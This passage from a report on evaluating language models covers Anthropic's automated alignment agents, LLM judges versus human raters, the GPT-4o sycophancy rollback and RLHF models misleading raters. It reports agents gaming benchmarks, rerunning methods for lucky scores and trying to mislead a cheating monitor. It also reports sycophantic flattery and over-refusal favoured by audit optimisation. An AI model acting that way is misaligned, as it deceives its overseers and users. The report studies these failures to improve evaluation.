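| Selected method, near the top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The selected method for prompt injection closed 86% of the gap to a perfect audit score of 1, using the closed-fraction formula, about as much as on the benchmarks. The selected method for deception closed only 28%, although the best benchmark score for deception was 82%. The lowest-ranked deception method made the model worse in the audit despite a positive benchmark score.

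Methods in the middle of the leaderboard already showed almost all the improvement found in the audits. Chen and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The models may have learned all they could from the benchmarks, the small models may have had little room left to improve, or progress may have continued too slowly to detect. Four methods per failure are too few to tell which is right. For a developer, the result is a reason to audit a few methods before running the second half of a search.

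The check on general capability was weak. It covered general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following, and rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the untrained model's on one of these tests. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a score could fall by about 11 to 13 points without triggering a rejection. Scores on IFEval, the instruction-following test, fell for all ten selected methods, and by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them. The mathematics score fell by 10 points in the reward-hacking run.

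Checking whether two intervals overlap is a much less sensitive test than calculating an interval for the difference. The second test would lower the threshold by a factor of √2, to about 8 or 9 points, and all five of those methods would have failed it. All ten runs showed a decline, which would happen only about once in 1,000 times if the runs were independent and training had no effect on instruction following. The runs were not fully independent, since some shared a model and all used the same prompts, but drops this large leave little doubt that training reduced instruction following. Anthropic nevertheless summarises the methods as working "without degrading capabilities". The abstract of the revised paper uses the more accurate phrase "largely preserving".

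In the main audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the scenarios and graded the conversations. If it doesn't recognise a form of deception, it will neither test for it nor penalise it. The benchmark results are partly independent evidence because some of the scoring followed fixed rules. But a second judge model from another company, or human grades for a sample of the transcripts, would have made the final test considerably stronger.

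As another monitoring step, Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, checked for cheating after each run. It flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, deliberately exploiting the winner's curse. In ten, it had built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer (some cases involved more than one of these). Only one flagged method, a lucky rerun, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

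The 2.4% is the rate of detected cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to mention attempts to cheat in its written reasoning. People could check this more directly by reading a random sample of the runs the monitor cleared.

### An early version of Claude Opus 4.8

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent could create training data but not change the training method. It tried more than 50 datasets, and the best, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

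The result is striking for so little data, but the evidence is weaker than in the main study. The agent was optimising the Petri score, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent final test, and 65% is the best of many attempts. The checkpoint had also already received some supervised training on alignment-relevant data. Anthropic calls the winning dataset roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but the agent had to improve only ten measured behaviours, whereas production training covers more, such as political bias. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

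Optimising against an audit also encourages excessive refusal, as two related experiments on open models showed. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring submission reached 48 out of 100 but failed a check for refusing harmless requests. The best submission that passed every check scored 21.6. Of the 73 submissions that Chen and colleagues rejected, 69 failed the refusal check. They used a similar check in the Opus 4.8 experiment. Without it, the search would probably have favoured models that refused too much.

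### What people did

People made most of the decisions about what to measure. In the August study, they chose the failures and the models, set the rules, and read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark. They checked that the labels were correct and that bad responses came from the intended failure rather than from misunderstanding the task. Such a small sample can reveal a badly made benchmark, but not a moderate error rate. If all 25 labels are right, up to 11% of the labels in the benchmark could still be wrong, at 95% confidence.

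The agents had to describe each method in a short paper before training, so that people could understand it without reading all the code. Because there were 1,601 methods, the researchers left much of the reading to Claude models, which sorted the methods into families and rated their complexity. In the April study, the researchers themselves examined the agents' methods and found that this took far less time than devising them. Anthropic concluded from that study that people should inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers.

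Neither study reports human ratings of the final models' responses, so it is unknown whether people would find the model trained against sycophancy more honest or merely more stubborn. Cost was probably not the reason for omitting them. The ten main searches cost at most $9,600 in model use, at $4 an hour for each agent. Having people compare each of the ten final models with its untrained version on 805 prompts would have cost about $8,000, at $1 per comparison.

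### Benchmarks in place of human judgement

Chen and colleagues argue that automating this kind of research is comparatively safe because benchmarks measure whether a method works. They are responding to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute. Bowkis and colleagues point out that many research tasks have no clear criterion of success, and that people make systematic errors when judging the results of some of them. An agent trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice.

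A benchmark avoids part of this problem. The researchers fix it before seeing any results, it applies the same rule to every method, and a persuasive write-up can't change the score. But the argument about optimisation also applies to benchmarks, because an agent that selects by score will tend to produce models whose faults the benchmarks don't measure, such as the loss of instruction following here. Bowkis and colleagues also describe alignment metrics as proxies, so people still have to judge what a good score implies about the model's behaviour elsewhere. They expect the problem to grow if agents also design the metrics, because a flaw in a metric would affect all the research that optimises it.

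The first version of the August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, stated that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a fix worked. The revision refers instead to benchmarks and evaluations specified in advance, and its title drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures. The revised wording is easier to defend, because people chose the benchmarks and language models graded some of the responses.

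The approach requires a benchmark to optimise against. Chen and colleagues note that some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have built one, and that others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so measuring them hundreds of times would take too long. They suggest building tools that turn a few transcripts of a new failure into a test, but someone would first have to notice the failure in those transcripts.

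## Deciding when people must judge

Neither of the two studies of automated research reported human ratings of its final models. By the end of a project, the scores usually look good and the release date is near, so a developer with no plan for human evaluation is likely to skip it. It is safer to decide beforehand which situations call for human raters. Meta's rule for Llama 2 was to have people validate each major version, which covers releases but not problems that arise between them.

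| Condition | How it shows | Human evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| A release, or a published claim that a model is better | People outside the team will rely on the result | Blind comparison with the previous version or the rival, on fresh prompts from the intended use |
| A gap smaller than the metric's known error | The interval for the difference includes zero, or the metric often disagreed with raters about gaps of this size | Blind comparison of those two variants only |
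| Two metrics that diverge | Reward rises while a judge's win rate falls, or two judges prefer different variants | Ratings of responses on which the metrics disagree, plus a random sample for the overall result |
| Models outside the range of the validation study | A new base model, a new kind of task, or scores higher than any in the study | A small repeat of the validation study on the new models |
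| A behaviour that no metric covers | A written requirement for the model has no matching test | Open-ended testing by experienced people, then ratings of that behaviour |
| A task the judge cannot do | The judge fails the task itself, or misses errors that the developer has planted | Review by experts who have the time and software to check the work |
| Testers' reports that contradict the scores | Testers dislike a version that scores well | A pause in the release while independent raters look for the suspected fault |

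Small gaps between variants are the most common, and raters can't always detect them. Detecting a true win rate of 51% takes about 19,600 comparisons, which would cost at least $19,600 at 2026 prices. If the choice matters little, the developer can keep the simpler variant and save the raters for more important decisions.

A gap between two models' scores can look large and still be within the metric's error. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open models for medicine and had LLM judges compare models' answers to difficult clinician-written cases. One of their models had a win rate of 58.8% against Google's MedGemma when Gemma 4 was the judge. With Qwen3.8 as the judge, the win rate was 52.8%, with a 95% interval of 49.0% to 56.6%, which includes 50%. They concluded only that their model was level with MedGemma or ahead of it. A stronger claim would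 have needed clinicians to compare the two models.

Readers of a published result also need to know how far to trust an automatic grader. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state whether they validated the grader against people and, if so, to report the number of human graders, their qualifications and the level of agreement.

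### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, then withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the update passed the company's checks.

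OpenAI develops such updates by testing many small changes separately, combining them into one model and evaluating the result. This update included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

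The combined model did well on the offline evaluations, automatic tests on fixed datasets covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. It also did well in A/B tests, in which OpenAI gave a small share of users the new version and compared their feedback and usage with other users'. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and no launch test measured sycophancy.

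OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model. Some said this one felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the positive results from users, and it launched the update.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and was complete on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

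The automatic metrics failed because they did not cover sycophancy. The offline evaluations may have been accurate about what they did measure. A validation study would not have helped, because there was no sycophancy score to compare with human ratings. However, OpenAI's Model Spec, which publicly describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Comparing that document line by line with the list of launch tests would have revealed the gap with almost no effort.

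The user ratings also misled OpenAI, even though they were human judgements. OpenAI trained the updated model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, then used the same kind of feedback as one of the measures in its A/B tests. This is much the same mistake as evaluating a policy with the reward model that trained it, and a larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

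Users were also judging replies to their own messages, soon after reading them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggesting that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and labels the response. A user who asks about a business plan may enjoy hearing that it is brilliant, but a stranger reading the same reply has less reason to. The case therefore supports using independent raters and specific questions, rather than simply collecting more human feedback.

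Lambert argues that OpenAI's training had grown more complex faster than its evaluations had improved, and that researchers tend to trust what they can measure over a tester's impression. This seems right, but the testers' warning looks clearer in hindsight. OpenAI does not say how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If they object to half of all updates, an objection alone is a poor reason to cancel one.

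Before deciding whether to launch, OpenAI could, for example, have asked independent raters to compare the old and new versions on 500 conversations in which a user describes a belief or a risky plan, and to say which reply was more flattering. At $1 to $10 per comparison, this would have cost $500 to $5,000 and perhaps delayed the launch by a week.

OpenAI changed its launch rules afterwards. It now treats problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is indirect or qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before its release. The rules don't specify how strong a tester's objection has to be to block a launch.

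### Code that passes its tests

Automatic scores can also overstate quality when the grader is a program. Programmers submit changes to a software project as pull requests, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge them. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, counts a model's change as correct if it passes the project's tests.

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 pull requests by five models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided all the maintainers' acceptance rates by 0.68. Even so, the models' rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, and maintainers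 would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

The unadjusted difference was 35 points. Dividing by 0.68 is valid only if maintainers wrongly reject good changes from models as often as good changes from people, and METR could not check this directly. The size of the gap is therefore less certain than the fact that there is one.

Some rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Maintainers accepted hardly a larger share of changes from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But on many problems where the earlier model's code had failed the tests, the later model's code passed them but was poorly written. A developer who looked only at test results would have seen clear progress, though it was of little use to a maintainer.

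METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and much smaller study, estimates how much work remains after the tests pass. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the tests in 38% of its runs. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its pull requests and found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. The researchers estimated that each of the four would take 26 minutes to repair, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for a person to do one of the tasks from scratch. They made these rough repair estimates for only four pull requests and without consulting the original programmers.

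The models had only one attempt, whereas a programmer revises a change after a review, so METR doesn't conclude that they were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model METR tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now old, but more recent work by the research group Epoch AI suggests that the problem persists. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly and held them to the staff's standards. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later test in which none of six models met the standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

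The tests were more reliable when they rejected a change. Maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 problems and found that the tests had wrongly rejected valid ones for only one. With so few problems, the true rate of such errors could be as high as 19%. A developer can therefore discard changes that fail the tests and pay maintainers to read only a sample of those that pass.

### Long projects and the Remote Labor Index

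Some work has no adequate automatic test. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 freelance projects, including architectural plans, animations and games, that took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

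Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but work could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards, particularly in design. They also judged that no automatic system could properly open and inspect so many kinds of file. Three people therefore evaluate each project, taking 11.4 minutes each on average, and the majority decides. Evaluating one model takes about 137 hours of human work, which is reasonable for a release but impractical for 200 variants.

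The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgements were reliable. The best agent's automation rate was only 2.5%, and two people who each accepted 3% of the work at random would still agree 94% of the time. Their comparisons of two agents' work, in which they could choose either one or a tie, are better evidence. They agreed on 56.9% of these, compared with 33% by chance, and directly contradicted each other on only 5.9%.

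The people who run the index later tried to automate the evaluation. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the judge they built, which opens the files in real applications and inspects them. They adjusted its threshold until it accepted about as much work from four earlier models as people had, then applied it to two newer models.

| Models | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
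|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, used to set the threshold | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

GPT-5.5 improved on the earlier models by about 15 points in the judge's evaluation but by three in people's. The judge had matched people's overall acceptance rate on the earlier models, but this did not ensure that it accepted the right projects, and the newer models produced work that looked better than it was. For example, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, alongside a crude and unfinished 3D model. An evaluator would have to open the 3D file to see how poor the model was.

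The judge's ranking of the models still had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, so the Center for AI Safety considers the judge useful for tracking relative progress but not for measuring absolute ability. This is fair, although much of the correlation probably comes from the large gap between old and new models. Threshold rules are risky because they depend on absolute scores. GPT-5.5, for example, would have met the rule "release when the judge accepts 15%". Scores have since moved much further from the range in which the judge was accurate. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports an automation rate of 41.3% for the model of the same name.

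The same problem can affect a training method. One method from Anthropic's agents scored high on small models, but when Anthropic tried it on a production model, it brought no clear improvement.

The automatic grader for *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, had a less severe problem. Expert comparisons took over an hour each, so OpenAI trained a model to imitate the experts. *GDPval* (2025) reports that this grader agreed with experts on 66% of comparisons, while experts agreed with one another on 71%. A grader this close to the human figure could be useful for choosing between variants, but the 66% doesn't show whether it will agree with experts as often on the next generation of models.

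### Where automatic grading held up

Automatic grading worked fairly well for HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025. Physicians wrote criteria for a good answer, such as advising the user to seek emergency care, and a language model checks whether an answer meets each one.

To check the grader, physicians graded 29,511 answers against 34 widely shared criteria. The measure of agreement is macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, "met" and "not met", F1 is

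F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

where a is the number of times the grader and a physician both gave that verdict, b the number of times only the grader did, and c the number of times only the physician did. Macro-F1 is the average of the two values, so a grader can't score well by always choosing the commoner verdict.

OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's grading with physicians' and reported a macro-F1 of 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written answers to medical questions, repeated the check on 3,000 of the graded answers and got 0.707. A grader that tossed a coin would score about 0.5 at best, so GPT-4.1 reproduced much, but not all, of the physicians' judgement. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), a benchmark of business problems, also uses a language model to grade answers against written criteria. Its automatic scores correlated with human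 scores at 0.54, close to the agreement between independent human graders.

HealthBench's grader probably did well because physicians had already done the hardest part, deciding what a good answer contains, and the grader only had to answer a narrow question about a text. Two LLM judges did much worse without such criteria in a check of the *MeditronFO* training data, where they found only three of six factual errors and one of four invented claims. Ten errors are too few for a reliable rate, but the contrast fits the earlier evidence that judges miss mistakes when they have no reference.

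Even if every verdict on a single criterion is correct, the total score can overstate an improvement, because a longer answer can meet more criteria. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model raised its HealthBench score from 39.4% to 49.3%, partly by making its answers longer. Correcting for length reduced the gain from 9.9 points to 4.6.

Matching human agreement also means little where people hardly agree. In their clinician comparisons, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues found a kappa of 0.31 on which answer was safer, both between their judge and clinicians and between clinicians themselves. The judge was no worse than a clinician, but neither's ratings could support a claim that one model was safer than another. Clearer instructions or a discussion of the disputed cases would be more useful here than replacing the raters.

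### Replacing raters or supplementing them

Researchers disagree about whether an automatic judge that has performed well can replace human raters. Some say it can if it passes a suitable test. Others would keep collecting human ratings and use the judge only to reduce how many are needed.

The argument for replacing human annotators with LLMs is that people are not perfect either. If an LLM agrees with people as well as another annotator would, hiring that annotator adds cost without adding much information. Some researchers now use the alternative annotator test to decide explicitly whether an LLM can replace human annotators. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a study of the inner workings of language models, three graduate students annotated 50 items for each of two tasks. One LLM judge passed the test against two of the three students and the other passed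 against all three, so the researchers relied on the judges for those evaluations.

Supporters of such tests don't expect every judge to pass. In *AltRA-Test*, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best of several prompting techniques for each judge. Some of the extra passes may be luck if the researchers used the same items to choose the prompt and to run the test. They also advise against using the test where agreement between people is below 0.2 on a scale that corrects for chance, because people then share too little judgement for the LLM to preserve.

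Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, objects that developers usually discard the human ratings once an LLM judge has passed validation. Errors that appear later then go unnoticed, which matters in areas such as mental health. Agreement can also vary greatly within one evaluation. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which the weighted kappa between experts and LLMs ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects, so an acceptable average could hide several aspects on which the judge was nearly useless. Kim would have the judge score everything and people rate a chosen sample, and the goal would still be to estimate the human ratings. Kim accepts that replacing human raters with a judge may be adequate for low-stakes benchmarks.

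Another objection concerns subjects on which people reasonably differ. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that LLM judges agree with one another more than people do, so using them to label hate speech, for example, risks losing the disagreement that a researcher should study. *AltRA-Test* partly concedes this. An LLM can pass the test while disagreeing with a smaller group of annotators, so the test's developers suggest testing each group separately.

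Human ratings depend on the particular people who give them, which is a weakness in a permanent standard. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts evaluate models on executives' decisions, defends human evaluation as the best method for open-ended tasks. But it acknowledges that other experts would have produced different numbers, and that adding newer models is infeasible once the original experts are unavailable. A model judge with a fixed version and prompt can score new models the same way it scored earlier ones.

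Whether an automatic judge should replace human raters or supplement them depends largely on whether the material will change after the judge is tested. For a fixed collection of texts, a judge that passes on a random sample should do about as well on the rest, so replacing the raters is reasonable. In the development of alignment algorithms, each round of training changes the responses and favours those the metric overrates. The Remote Labor Index judge was accurate on average for one generation of models and overestimated the next by a factor of two to three. For a model in training, it is therefore better to supplement the raters than to replace them. The extra cost is modest, since the developer needs fresh human ratings anyway to find out whether the judge would still pass.

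### Answers that a program can check

Developers should use a program instead of human raters when it can establish whether an answer is right. A rater who checks a long calculation is slower than the program, costs more and makes more mistakes. A model that has learned to sound convincing can also mislead raters, but tone doesn't affect a comparison with the correct number. Expert opinion also varies considerably. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted. Their judgement was valuable for deciding whether code was fit to merge, but a test is a better way to check whether a function returns the right value.

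When a program scores the answers, people are more useful for checking the program than for scoring answers themselves. Tests in coding benchmarks often come from the original pull request, and OpenAI points out that they can be too strict because they were written to check one particular change, not every correct solution. A developer should have someone read a sample of rejected answers for correct ones in an unexpected form, and a sample of accepted answers for shortcuts. If the reader finds no mistakes in 50 rejected answers, the error rate among rejections could still be up to about 6%, at 95% confidence. If the reader does find a mistake, the developer should correct the rule and score every variant again, because overruling the program only on the answers someone happened to read would favour the variants whose answers were read most.

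## Running the human evaluation and combining it with automatic scores

Before most releases, developers have to establish through human evaluation whether people prefer the new version of a model to the old one. A reliable answer often takes more comparisons than the budget allows, and raters make mistakes. Automatic scores can reduce the number of human ratings needed, though usually by less than developers hope.

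### Designing the comparison

Raters must be able to tell a good response from a bad one. Crowdworkers can judge which of two replies is clearer or friendlier, but noticing a wrong dose takes a doctor or pharmacist. Experts can cost ten times as much, so it makes sense to give them only the questions that need their knowledge. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers mark errors in 900 responses. The crowdworkers agreed closely on whether a response was a refusal (0.94 on Gwet's AC1) but less on whether it was factually wrong (0.64). Raters should also not be the people who wrote the prompts, since users judging replies to their own messages liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

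Choosing between two responses is easier than rating each on a scale, and it can reveal small differences. But a win rate only measures a model against its opponent, while ratings can be compared with those from later rounds if raters use the scale consistently. Hosking and colleagues combined the two methods by showing raters two responses side by side and asking them to score each from 1 to 5. Pairwise preferences are usually enough to choose between two versions. If the developer also wants to know about a particular fault, such as invented facts, a second group of raters should check for it, so that an overall preference doesn't bias their judgement.

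Raters should not know which model wrote which response. The developer should hide the models' names, randomise the order of the responses, and remove clues such as a model introducing itself. Attention checks help identify careless raters. For their check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a response with one that the same model had written for a different prompt, and raters gave the mismatched response the lower score more than 97% of the time.

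The prompts should come from the intended use, and nobody should have used them to train, tune or select either version. If the developer plans to compare results across several releases, each new group of raters should also repeat about 100 old comparisons so that the developer can run the statistical cross-check described in *EuroExec*.

Before collecting any ratings, the developer should write down which two versions to compare, how many comparisons to collect, how to count ties, which raters to exclude and what result would block the release. Otherwise, the developer may stop as soon as the results look good. If the developer tests the result after each fifth of the ratings and stops at the first significant difference, the chance of finding a difference when there is none rises from 5% to about 14%.

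### How many comparisons to collect

The number depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For a true win rate p, a two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting that p differs from 50% if the number of comparisons is

n = [ 1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √( p(1 − p) ) ]² / ( p − 0.5 )²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call power. The 0.5, which is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5, is the standard deviation of a single comparison if the models are equal, and the square root of p(1 − p) is the standard deviation if the true win rate is p. Near 50%, the formula gives about 2 divided by the square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number of comparisons.

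| True win rate | Comparisons needed | Cost at $1 each | Cost at $10 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 190 | $190 | $1,900 |
| 55% | about 780 | $780 | $7,800 |
| 52% | about 4,900 | $4,900 | $49,000 |

If the analysis leaves out ties, these numbers refer only to comparisons with a winner. Nearly a third of the comparisons between Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT were ties. At that rate, a developer would need about 1,140 comparisons to get 780 with a winner.

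A common mistake is to count three ratings of the same prompt as three independent comparisons. If ratings of the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, then m ratings on each of n prompts are worth only

n · m / ( 1 + (m − 1) ρ )

independent comparisons. Suppose two raters agree on 65% of evenly matched pairs, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.3. With three raters per prompt, the developer would need about 416 prompts and 1,250 ratings to match 780 prompts with one rating each. For measuring a win rate, it is therefore cheaper to use more prompts than more raters per prompt, unless suitable prompts are scarce. Repeated ratings are still necessary to measure how often people agree, but a subset is enough. Hosking and colleagues collected five repeat annotations for a random 200 pairs.

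### Confident answers

A larger sample won't correct a bias that most raters share. Hosking and colleagues compared crowdworkers' overall scores with other crowdworkers' judgements of ten types of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's request lowered it much less, so a model could get more facts wrong and still have a good average score.

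In a second experiment, the researchers instructed models to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious and uncertain way. Crowdworkers did not see these instructions. For each type of error, the researchers checked 300 of the responses themselves. Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more of them in the assertive responses. They also thought the cautious responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer, partly because the cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims.

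The researchers acknowledge that their own annotations are not an unbiased standard, because they knew what they were testing. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, but this doesn't establish which influences the other, since good answers may sound more confident.

Having someone check the facts separately, with access to sources, can help, but a bad impression of a response can still influence a rater who is asked only about facts. Crowdworkers marked responses as less factual when they belonged to a different prompt, even though the instructions said to judge the facts regardless of the prompt. Trained raters with clear examples should do better, but they cost more.

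Raters can also favour long answers, as Stiennon and colleagues' labellers did with summaries. A developer can use a regression like the one AlpacaEval applies to its judge's preferences to estimate the win rate at equal length. The extra text may be useful, so it is best to report the win rate with and without this correction.

### Wrong answers that persuade

Training a model can also change how accurately raters judge it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested two 7-billion-parameter models before and after RLHF. One answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs. Both tasks had known correct answers, so the researchers could measure the raters' mistakes.

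The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers for the questions and ten students with programming experience for the code. The readers had three minutes for each answer, and the students had ten minutes for each program. No evaluator knew whether a response came from the model before or after RLHF, and none saw the same question twice. The researchers tried two reward models for the questions, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena.

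| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Raters' overall error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

RLHF barely improved the models' correctness in any of the three cases, but a developer who relied on these raters would have reported progress on both tasks. With the task-specific reward, the raters were less accurate than random guessing.

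The students spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so the raters had not become careless. But the programs had become harder to read and often passed all the students' tests even when they failed the full set. The question-answering model had learned to fabricate more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers.

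The set-up made errors likely. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes most people well over three minutes to read. For the programs, Wen, Zhong and colleagues rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. When they rewarded full correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people much less often. The experiment therefore doesn't show that all RLHF has this effect, but in practice raters are often in a hurry, and rewards are often designed to match their judgments.

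A developer can test for the problem by including questions with known answers and comparing how often raters approve wrong answers from each version. Detecting a rise as large as 41% to 65% takes about 70 wrong answers per version. If the rate has risen, raters need more time, better tools or more expertise. The check works only where someone can establish the correct answer. Reading a few examples is a poor substitute because wrong answers can mislead developers too.

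### More than one reasonable answer

Sometimes raters disagree because the question has no single right answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a rater thinks two answers are reasonable but has to pick one.

Suppose 40% of raters consider a reply toxic, 30% consider it harmless, and 30% think it depends on what "toxic" means. If the undecided raters split evenly when they have to choose, 55% will say "toxic". An LLM judge with the same distribution of views might always answer "harmless" in unclear cases, and so say "toxic" only 40% of the time. A validation study would find a 15-point difference, even though the judge and the raters consider the same answers reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that it's impossible to tell from single answers how many raters found both options reasonable,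 unless the instructions specify how to answer in such cases.

The researchers compared eight commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. On one toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by agreement with forced choices, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. When the researchers allowed for several reasonable answers, Mistral ranked first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with human ones than Mistral's. In the later NeurIPS version of the paper, which has nine judges, the largest such loss is 31%. The datasets contained only forced choices, so these figures depend on an assumption about how many people would have accepted both answers. The researchers simulated this with a range of values.

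The best remedy is to add an option such as "either could apply" or "tie" and tell raters exactly when to use it. If that isn't possible, raters can tick every answer they find reasonable. For data that already exist, the experiments found that asking both kinds of question about 100 items was almost as good as having complete data. Ticking several answers takes more effort and may cost more, and the method doesn't cover continuous scores. The developer also has to decide how to treat items with more than one reasonable answer. A content filter for children might block every reply that could reasonably count as toxic, while a tool for historians might not.

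### Publishing the best of several scores

Public arenas avoid some of these problems, because thousands of users vote blind on their own fresh prompts. But a company can test several versions and publish only the best score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and that Google tested ten between January and March 2025.

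To find out how much this could help, they submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so the 17-point difference could easily be due to chance. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, raised this objection in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, but chance differences are also what make choosing the higher score misleading. If 27 equally good variants each had a margin of error that large, the highest score would be about 22 points too high on average, and a 22-point gap corresponds to a win rate of 53% instead of 50%.

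LMArena estimates the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the benefit shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. With 3,000 votes per variant, the winner's curse is about 14 points, close to LMArena's figure.

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how many votes a score is based on. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but they report its result as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena objects that they chose the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily, so the result is best ignored.

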